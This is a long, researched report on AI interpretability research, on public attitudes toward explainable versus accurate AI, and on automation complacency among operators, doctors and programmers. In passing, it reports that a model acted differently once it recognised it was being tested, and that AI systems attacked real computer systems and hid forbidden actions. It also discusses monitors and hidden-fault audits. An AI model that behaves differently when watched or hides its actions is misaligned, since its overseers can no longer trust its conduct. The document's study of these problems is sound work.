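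Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, though Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. When its researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model's responses included references to the bridge in unrelated conversations. They also traced short chains of features. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active and combined with one for "capital" to produce the answer, Austin.

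He hoped this work would lead to an "MRI for AI", a scan that could reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, and he bet strongly that it would exist within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and found it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work." Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, a more ambitious goal than his own bet.

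His evidence that a scan would be useful was weaker than his evidence that features exist. In one exercise, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise showed that these tools can help, but not that they are necessary.

### DeepMind's results with sparse autoencoders

A month before Amodei's essay, DeepMind's interpretability team had announced that it was cutting back its work on sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of 2024. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, recalls that for the first half of that year they kept improving one metric, which measured how well an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations. Nobody could tell how much a slightly smaller error mattered, and he doesn't think he learned much.

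The team then tested the method on detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a model, among other tasks. They compared it with a linear probe, which is about the simplest such detector possible. To build one, researchers collect harmful and harmless requests, record the model's activations for each, and fit a weighted sum of those activations that is high for the harmful ones. The sum has the same form as the bank's three-term loan formula, but with thousands of terms. The probe did better than detectors built from the autoencoder's features.

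The researchers had expected that a detector built on the readable features would at least work better on unfamiliar kinds of request. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that prediction seems to have been largely false. Results were similarly poor when they tried to use features to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

Sparse autoencoders were a poor way to detect or change something researchers could already name, but they did help generate hypotheses when researchers didn't know what to look for. For instance, they revealed signals inside a model for whether it can recall facts about a given person, and signs of planning ahead. A probe can't do that, because somebody has to choose the target and label examples first.

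### The argument from size

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and the writer Laura Hiscott thought such disappointments were to be expected. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argued that an advanced model cannot have an explanation that is both short and complete. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, roughly a billion times less. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller. They quoted Hinton's 2018 remark that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago."

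Researchers can shorten an explanation by keeping only the main patterns, but this leaves out the rare cases. On this view, much of a model's size goes into handling those cases, and accidents tend to happen in them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also reviewed earlier attempts to understand AI models. "Saliency maps" are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that decided an image model's answer, but a 2020 paper found that the maps hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of texts. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the neurons behind a single task in a model with 70 billion weights, but those neurons explained less of the model's behavior when the task's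 format changed slightly.

A model's size is a good reason to doubt that a short account could cover everything it does, but few people need such an account. A bank may need to know only whether its network uses nationality. Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines is exact and fits on one line, although it leaves out every pipe and valve. A long explanation can also be useful if people can search it, as they do a street map or a tax code. The failures on the list are more troubling than the argument from size, because in several of them a convincing explanation turned out to be wrong.

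Even these critics want to look inside models. They propose starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, as psychologists start from behaviour and meteorologists from weather fronts. Hendrycks helped develop this method, called representation engineering, and the critics report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. Their judgment that a decade of mechanistic research had brought almost no return may partly reflect their preference for this competing method.

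### Narrower goals at DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind's team set out its new approach in December 2025 and called it pragmatic. The researchers had been "disappointed by the amount of progress" that they and others had made towards complete reverse-engineering. They listed several obstacles. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which hides what the first part did. Models now write long chains of reasoning and use other software as they go, so there is far more to explain. Engineers can design networks to be readable from the start, like the small ones that OpenAI's researchers traced, but the team saw no sign that this would become efficient enough for the largest models.

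The team now starts with a practical goal and picks a task on today's models that would show progress towards it. It tries the simplest method first and invents a new one only if that fails. Projects that start from curiosity run for about two weeks before somebody asks what task could test the findings.

Its main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Anthropic ran its usual tests for misbehaviour and found none, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt that described a test and on one that described a real user, then subtracted the difference between them while the model ran. This weakened the model's internal signal that it was being tested, and it misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases.

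They did this with one pair of prompts and very little knowledge of how the rest of the model works, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This is a strong argument for simple tools. But as DeepMind's researchers acknowledge, nobody can be sure how much of the 8 per cent is behaviour the model had been hiding and how much is a side effect of interfering with its activations. Researchers who understood the model better could tell the two apart.

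DeepMind's researchers call the older goal one bet among several and want to judge it by what people can do with the results.

Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar change a year later. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had shifted to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

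Lindsey says that safety work at Anthropic now needs the team's help. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic also worries that reading what models write will reveal less, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but tools that translate its internal activity into ordinary text are improving. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor deployed models, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

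When Lindsey wrote, Anthropic was well short of the goal Amodei had set for 2027. The team's new priorities still fit that goal, because Amodei wanted a scan that finds problems, and a doctor can use a scan to find a tumour without an account of every cell. The team has set aside only the belief that it must first map the whole network.

### Evidence that networks are easier to read

While Anthropic's team was moving away from complete explanation, Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, reported that superposition, the main obstacle to it, might not exist. Nick Cammarata had helped to discover some of the textbook examples of superposition before he joined Goodfire. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread those examples.

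The best-known muddled neuron, in an image network called InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Hardly any neurons in the network's last layer made sense. Cammarata now blames flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. When he trained versions of the same size on the same images, but with ordinary modern improvements, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer. Smaller versions had broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger version had several for different kinds, but they did not mix unrelated things.

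He reports much the same for language models. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with public weights, he looked separately at what drives each neuron strongly up and what drives it strongly down. About 90 per cent of these "poles" had one main function and about 7 per cent had two related functions. He did not yet understand another 2 to 4 per cent. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in an older model interpretable, by its most generous measure.

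On his account, many neurons look muddled because what they detect has changed over time. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find its responses random.

Cammarata warns against taking the percentages too seriously. They depend on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weaker responses one includes. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict judge might count as separate jobs.

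In November, his colleagues published firmer measurements of a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. The model's predictions therefore seem to depend mostly on strongly active neurons, which are also the easiest to describe.

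AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong responses, word by word, well enough to repair 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The 73 per cent figure is more informative, because distinguishing, for example, a passage about Colorado from random text is fairly easy. The descriptions leave about a quarter of the effect unexplained, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

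Support also came from outside Goodfire. On a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates a neuron and what it adds to a model's output, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a model from Meta responds both to questions about a password-cracking program and to questions about the Gospels. It pushes the model towards the word "John" each time, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, so these seemingly unrelated triggers have the same effect. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

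Shone and Dunlap then tried using neurons for safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that the neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind had found the same of sparse autoencoders. Neurons did help an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model.

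On 14 November a writer on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, asked which texts Goodfire had used. The writer, testingthewaters, argued in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that a theory's strength shows in new situations, and that people wanted interpretability in the first place because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar ones. The post proposes using harder material, including gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that a model must learn on the spot. It also suggests a simple test of whether a description of the neurons predicts the model's behaviour any better than reading the prompt does.

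These are fair requests, especially after what happened with BERT. A neuron may have one clear function in encyclopaedia articles and a different one in a prompt designed to confuse the model.

Labelling a model's neurons is also far from enough to explain the model. The bank's loan network has 200 neurons in its middle layers. If somebody labelled every one of them correctly, the bank could at last check whether any stands for nationality. That would be a real gain, but the bank still could not say in a sentence why an applicant got 0.86, because the score depends on how all 200 combine. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million such neurons, and if 2 to 4 per cent of their poles remain obscure, roughly 65,000 to 130,000 responses are unexplained.

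The money at stake is another reason to want outside tests. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Qwen's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks on texts they choose.

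### Tsimerman and a mathematical theory

All these researchers study networks much as biologists study cells, by looking at one part after another. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who holds a Fields Medal, wants a theory in addition to such studies. In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), he calls mathematics critical to understanding a technology's foundations precisely and rigorously. According to Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, Tsimerman decided in July to join OpenAI because he thought a laboratory that builds AI was the best place to work on its safety. In September he co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, will skip peer review to publish quickly.

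In 2017 Rahimi had regretted the lack of such a theory, and a well-known experiment shows why it is hard to find. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly labelled a standard set of 50,000 small photographs, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". Ordinary image networks memorised all the false labels, but did no better than chance on new pictures. Networks of the same design trained on the true labels did well on new pictures. The usual mathematical guarantees could not explain this success, because they applied only to systems too limited to memorise arbitrary data.

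A general theory of neural networks might be as valuable as Carnot's theory of steam engines, but it might also have the same limitation. Engineers couldn't use Carnot's formula to tell which boiler would burst, and a theorem about networks in general may not help researchers tell whether a particular model is deceiving its users.

### Why researchers lowered their aims

The success of opaque systems explains the earlier change well. Breiman, LeCun and Hinton all argued from results, and each thought that demanding explanation or theory would hold back methods that worked. That success explains the recent changes poorly, since researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic still study the inner workings of models. Anthropic wants more of this research, partly because its models have misbehaved.

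Urgency can't be the whole reason either. In April 2025 Amodei cited the same urgency to argue that companies should put more into finding features and circuits. DeepMind's researchers also write that they would want quick tests of usefulness even if human-level AI were 20 years away. Fear of running out of time may have determined when the teams changed course, but it doesn't explain why they chose partial methods over better autoencoders.

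DeepMind and Anthropic had to choose between complete explanation and everyday safety work because complete explanation proved difficult. If sparse autoencoders had worked as hoped, the two would have been the same project. DeepMind's admission of disappointment is also credible because it doesn't make the team look good. Anthropic puts its safety needs first, which is the more flattering reason, but it also cites the difficulty.

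The views of the thousands of AI researchers who have never worked on interpretability are harder to judge, because people seldom publish their reasons for not studying something. Breiman's argument is probably enough for many of them, since a model that scores well gets published or sold even if no one can explain it.

If Goodfire is right, some of the difficulty came from the method rather than the networks, and researchers may return to the older goal. A good test would be to use descriptions of a model's neurons to predict a failure that nobody has seen yet, on the sort of prompt that testingthewaters lists, and then run the prompt.

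## Does the public still want explanations once an AI system is accurate?

Most people say they want explanations even when an AI system is accurate, although more than a billion people use AI that nobody can fully explain. In surveys and experiments from 2019 to 2026, most people rated explanations as important even for systems that researchers described as accurate. Their answers varied much more when an explanation would make the system less accurate, and depended on how much accuracy they would lose and what the system was deciding.

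### When an explanation costs nothing

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) report seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that each system be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The researchers called a system explainable if somebody could explain its decisions in non-technical terms. On a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important), the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Representative samples of Americans and Britons later gave an average rating of about 3.7 across all the uses.

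Another study tested what makes explanations matter more. The researchers gave 84 people descriptions of five decisions, each in four versions. In one of the decisions, an AI chose who would get a flu vaccine. High stakes raised people's ratings of how much an explanation mattered by 0.85 points, and scarcity, such as a shortage of vaccines, raised them by 0.49.

Accuracy made much less difference. A sample of 261 Americans rated how important explanations were for systems that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. They thought explanations slightly less important for the more accurate systems, but even at 90 per cent the average importance rating was above 3.7.

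Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, found much the same with a method closer to a real choice. They showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of invented systems for screening applications and asked which they would rather face. The systems' features varied at random, including how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected and whether they gave a "meaningful explanation". This design, called a conjoint experiment, varies each feature independently so that researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

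An explanation made job seekers 12.8 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent raised that likelihood by 28.5 points, and having a person make the final decision raised it by about 27.

The value applicants placed on an explanation changed by less than five points between the best and worst error rates, a difference that Wang and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat as negligible. This suggests that applicants didn't want explanations only as a way to catch mistakes, because then they would have valued them more when mistakes were common. But even the best error rate meant turning away one good applicant in ten, and people might care less about explanations from a nearly flawless system.

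Some people also care how a system reasons. The paper *Position* (2026) argues for AI that reasons as humans do. Its survey asked people to suppose that several systems were equally accurate, and 86.6 per cent could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the one with human-like reasoning. That is a low bar, since respondents had to imagine only one such situation to say yes.

### When an explanation costs accuracy

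In their last two studies, Nussberger and colleagues had participants move a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In the first of these, 112 people judged all four combinations of stakes and scarcity for each of the five decisions. In the second, 1,344 people, chosen to match the American population, each saw only one combination.

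Both groups leaned towards accuracy, averaging −0.36 and −0.32 on a scale where zero was the midpoint and negative scores favoured accuracy. High stakes moved the answers towards accuracy by 0.42 points in the first study and 0.28 in the second, and scarcity moved them by 0.30 and 0.15. People were therefore most willing to give up explanations in the cases where they had called explanations most important when asked about them alone. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because someone deciding about a deadly flu can want both accuracy and explanations more than usual and still think a wrong decision is worse than an unexplained one.

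The preference was also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and many people must have leaned towards explanation. Nussberger and colleagues call the effects of stakes and scarcity in the larger study "extremely small". They also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer "mistakes", which may have made it more attractive. The slider also favoured accuracy, because a system that is never right is useless however well people can explain it.

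*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries that had five days to consider this trade-off. The juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, each with 18 people chosen to resemble the population of England. They questioned expert witnesses, discussed four decisions and voted on which of three systems should make each one.

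System A was an expert system, like MYCIN. It could explain its reasoning in full but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was a random forest, Breiman's method. It matched the experts, and people could see which factors mattered to it but not how. System C used deep learning, beat the experts and gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Decision | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation, most accurate |
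|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing among job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Predicting whether an offender will reoffend | 15 | 13 | 8 |

System C won 86 per cent of the votes for stroke and 92 per cent for kidneys, but only 25 per cent for recruitment and 22 per cent for criminal justice. The recruitment result is the least certain because 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose System B, while the Manchester jury split evenly among the three systems.

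In the medical cases, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and waste fewer kidneys. One wrote that without an accurate diagnosis there would be no basis for treatment, so the explanation came second. Another compared a kidney patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that they won but not the order in which the balls came up. Jurors had also heard that most stroke patients don't ask how doctors reached the diagnosis.

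Jurors who wanted explanations thought about how people could use them. A rejected applicant could learn what to improve, an offender could see what to work on, and staff could notice if the data were biased. Jurors also doubted that there is always one best person for a job, so accuracy seemed less important in hiring.

Some jurors who disagreed with the majority worried that doctors would lose their skills or follow a machine's bad advice, and asked who would be responsible if a wrong diagnosis killed somebody. Others thought an AI system might correct the biases of individual police officers.

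Some jurors who voted against System C in criminal justice seem to have doubted its accuracy more than they wanted an explanation. One doubted that AI could judge anything as abstract as the potential to reoffend. Another thought accuracy mattered less there "because the data [are] so subjective anyway". They had good reason to be sceptical, because police records show only the reoffending that somebody detected, whereas a hospital can find out whether a transplanted kidney works.

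The juries also heard different kinds of witnesses. A patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity spoke about the medical cases. Recruiters and criminal justice experts, who came from the side that would use the systems, spoke about the other two. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that this may have affected the comparison, but they still conclude that entitling everyone to an explanation in every case might not serve people's interests.

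### Surveys in which patients preferred explanations

A survey of 1,027 Danes by Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, seems to contradict the juries. It also used a conjoint design. Each person saw 12 sets of three imaginary hospital systems and, from each set, picked one or "None of these". The most important feature was whether a doctor remained responsible for the decision, which had 46.8 per cent of the total weight. Explanation had 27.3 per cent, testing for discrimination 14.8 per cent, and the system's performance only 6.6 per cent.

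Performance counted for so little partly because every system offered was at least as good as a doctor, while the explanations ranged from as good as a doctor's to none at all. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that performance would probably have mattered more if some systems had been worse than doctors. They left such systems out because they did not expect hospitals to adopt them.

The published scores make a closer comparison possible. Each version of a feature has a score, and adding the scores shows how attractive a combination was on average:

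- As good as a doctor, with an explanation as good as a doctor's: −0.32 + 1.11 = 0.79
- As good as a doctor, with a poorer explanation: −0.32 − 0.27 = −0.59
- Significantly better than a doctor, with no explanation: 0.27 − 0.84 = −0.57

The Danes clearly preferred the first combination to the third. The British jurors did not have that choice, because their only fully explained system performed worse than an expert. Their choice between Systems B and C was more like the choice between the second and third combinations, which the Danes liked almost equally. Across the two medical decisions, jurors preferred C to B by 64 votes to 7. The two groups did disagree, but by less than the figures of 27.3 and 6.6 per cent suggest.

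A much larger survey is harder to reconcile with the juries. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Patients were asked to choose between an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" whose decision path could be understood and one with "a higher accuracy" whose path nobody could follow. About 70 per cent chose the less accurate AI that could be understood.

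The wording probably explains some of the difference. A patient could take "high" and "higher" to mean 97 and 98 per cent, whereas a juror who wanted a full explanation had to accept a system worse than a human expert. The jurors also heard five days of evidence before answering. The patients did not, and 72 per cent of them said they knew little or nothing about AI. But there were only 36 jurors, and most patients will encounter medical AI in a waiting room much like the ones where the survey was filled in.

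Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to remove the wish for explanations. The review *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients gave explainability a weight of 26.6 per cent and accuracy 20.6 per cent. The gap was wider among patients who had already used AI, who gave explainability 29.5 per cent and accuracy 16.0 per cent.

These results suggest that people will give up a limited amount of accuracy for an explanation. They give up less when a mistake could kill someone, and more when they can use the explanation to improve their chances or challenge the decision.

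### Before and after ChatGPT

Nussberger and colleagues gathered their data between 2019 and 2021, and the juries met in 2019. Few people then had talked to a capable chatbot, so their answers might have changed since. Two British surveys offer some evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) questioned more than 4,000 adults in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) questioned 3,513 people in late 2024, when 40 per cent had used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

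In the second survey, 62 per cent thought that an explanation should always accompany an automated decision, and only 8 per cent thought accuracy more important than an explanation. The results had changed little in two years. However, the question did not specify how much less accurate a system would be if it had to provide explanations, so people could support explanations without considering a large loss of accuracy.

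Younger people were more flexible. People aged 18 to 34 most often said that systems should sometimes give an explanation even if this reduces their accuracy. People over 55 most often said that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. Support for requiring an explanation every time may weaken if today's young adults keep their views as they age, but the two surveys were too close together to show whether those views will last.

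Another limitation of the trade-off studies, which repeating them today would not remove, is that the researchers simply told participants how accurate each system was. Outside a study, a patient has to take somebody's word for that, and the figure may come from tests that overstate the system's accuracy. One reason to want an explanation is to check such claims, but participants who already know the accuracy don't need an explanation for that. In this respect, the studies probably underestimate how much people want explanations.

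The studies may overestimate how much the public wants explanations, because the imaginary explanations were free and nobody warned participants that the explanations might be wrong. Real ones can mislead, as saliency maps did. Van der Veer and colleagues also point out that a simple model sometimes predicts as well as a complex one, so in some cases people may not have to choose between accuracy and explanation.

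### What people do

OpenAI announced in its September 2026 *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, and by that reasoning these users don't much mind using a system that nobody can fully explain.

The inference is weak, because these users had no access to an equally good chatbot whose workings anyone could explain. Many also use chatbots for small tasks, and Nussberger and colleagues found that people cared least about explanations when little was at stake. Chatbots also give reasons when asked, and users who find those reasons convincing, rightly or not, may not feel that they lack an explanation.

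The popularity of ChatGPT is poor evidence of what a refused loan applicant would want, because chatbot users have chosen to use AI, whereas a loan applicant may not know that a model is involved. Only 24 per cent of people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 survey had heard of AI that predicts whether someone will repay a loan.

Even people who know about a system and distrust it may go along with it. On a five-point scale, the job seekers in the study by Wang and colleagues rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8 per cent doubted its legitimacy but planned to apply anyway. People who need a job can't easily avoid employers whose methods they dislike.

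Not understanding AI doesn't necessarily put people off it, and may even attract them. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked 36 executives at a European insurer whether they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about AI or less, and all 36 chose those who know more. But in seven studies, people who knew less about AI were generally more receptive to it.

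In one of these, 234 American students took a 25-question test about AI and rated how much they would use a chatbot for written assignments, from not at all (1) to handing in its text unchanged (5). Students with ten more correct answers gave ratings about half a point lower. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, people who scored lower on such a test were more inclined to prefer AI to a person for five tasks. They were also more likely to think of AI as magical, which statistically accounted for part of the difference.

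In a further study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were somewhat more interested in using it, even though they thought it less capable and feared it more, so their enthusiasm did not come from greater confidence in the results. They were impressed by AI because they could not see how it worked, whereas Latour described people who stop noticing a machine because it runs well.

The studies show only a correlation, and knowing about AI in general is different from knowing why a model gave a particular answer. The pattern also reversed for tasks that people don't associate with distinctly human qualities, where people who knew more about AI were keener on it.

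Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to demystify AI may make it less appealing, which gives companies a commercial reason to explain less. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) invites marketers to discuss when encouraging excitement about AI's "magic" becomes misleading to customers.

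## Do people check a system less as it proves reliable?

People often check a machine less once it has worked steadily for a while. Psychologists showed this in the laboratory decades before anyone used a chatbot. Doctors and programmers who use today's AI also let through errors they are supposed to catch. But checking takes time, so it can be sensible to check a system less if it is seldom wrong. A drop in checking therefore doesn't by itself show that people have become complacent.

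### Bainbridge's ironies

By the early 1980s engineers had given much of the routine control of chemical plants and aircraft to machines, and left a person to watch in case something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that hardly anyone can do this job well. Experiments had found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge added that operators will not monitor automatic controls effectively once the controls have worked acceptably for a long time. Managers tried to keep operators alert by making them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

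Even an alert operator would struggle to check the computer's decisions. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has little basis for judging that either. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She wrote that where people must check the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. A bank could meet that condition with the three-term loan formula, but not with the network of 30,100 weights.

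She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can fix it. Chatbot errors are hard to notice because a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one.

Bainbridge did not think more checking was always better. She cited a study in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they made every decision themselves and then had the extra work of checking the computer.

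### The flight simulator experiment

Bainbridge relied on other people's studies and her knowledge of industry. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the main experiment.

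In one experiment, 24 adults did three tasks at once on a computer flight simulator. They did two by hand, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred and keeping two fuel tanks at the right level. For the third, the computer monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. Each gauge drifted four times in every ten-minute block, so each block had 16 faults.

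For some participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 (87.5 per cent) or 9 of 16 (56.25 per cent). For the others, it switched between those two rates every block. Everyone worked for four half-hour sessions, and in the last 20 minutes the computer stopped catching faults altogether.

In the first ten minutes, participants with the erratic computer and those with the steady one did not differ significantly in how many of the computer's missed faults they noticed, but they did in every block after that. The erratic computer's users were soon noticing more than 80 per cent of these faults, while the steady computer's users continued to notice far fewer. When the computer stopped working, the steady computer's users improved but still did not catch up.

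The researchers were surprised to find no significant difference between the people whose computer caught 87.5 per cent of faults and those whose computer caught 56.25 per cent. People neglected even a machine that missed nearly half the faults, as long as the rate was constant. So the experiment shows that people watch a steady machine less closely than an erratic one, but not that they watch a good machine less closely than a poor one. With so few people in each group, though, it could easily have missed a moderate difference between good and poor machines.

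People also missed failures because other tasks competed for their attention. When the gauges were the only task, they detected the computer's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was steady. Participants neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. The researchers had told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, though they had also warned them that it was not completely reliable. Many jobs divide attention in the same way, because employers usually buy automated systems so that staff can spend their time on something else.

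*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both novices and experts become complacent, and that practice alone does not eliminate the problem.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical researchers usually call overreliance "automation bias". The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a clear demonstration by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build up the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

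These are very large drops, and experience only partly protected against them. But every radiologist saw the same ten correct suggestions first. Without a comparison group that saw mistakes from the start, we can't tell how much those early correct suggestions contributed to the drops.

Later trials used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious mistakes into three of the six recommendations.

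Graders, who did not know which advice each doctor had received, gave an average score of 73.3 per cent to doctors with the altered advice and 84.9 per cent to those with good advice. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points. That gap is averaged over all six cases, so if it arose entirely in the three with mistakes, it was about 28 points across those three. The trial had no group of doctors working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given advice that was wrong half the time would have done better with none.

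*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included unaided doctors for comparison. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose illnesses the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but in some the doctor could not see them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8 per cent of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8 per cent of the time if not.

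Doctors working without the assistant therefore made the same mistake as it did more than a third of the time. A study that counted every such match as overreliance would greatly exaggerate the problem. The remaining 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Doctors also listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3 per cent without it. The researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant, so an independent replication would be useful.

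These experiments are good evidence that wrong advice misleads doctors, including trained ones. They provide little evidence about how doctors' checking changes over months of good results, because each tested doctors on a small number of cases. The two experiments with planted errors also had an unusually high proportion of bad advice. Doctors might be even less watchful with a system that hardly ever fails.

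### Programmers who approve commands

Anthropic has records of people using an AI system over much longer periods. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for permission before each command or file change, unless the user switched the requests off.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how users' habits change as they gain experience with an AI agent. The Decoder reported that new users let the agent work without asking for any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) to about 9 per cent, according to the Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces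 Anthropic's text.

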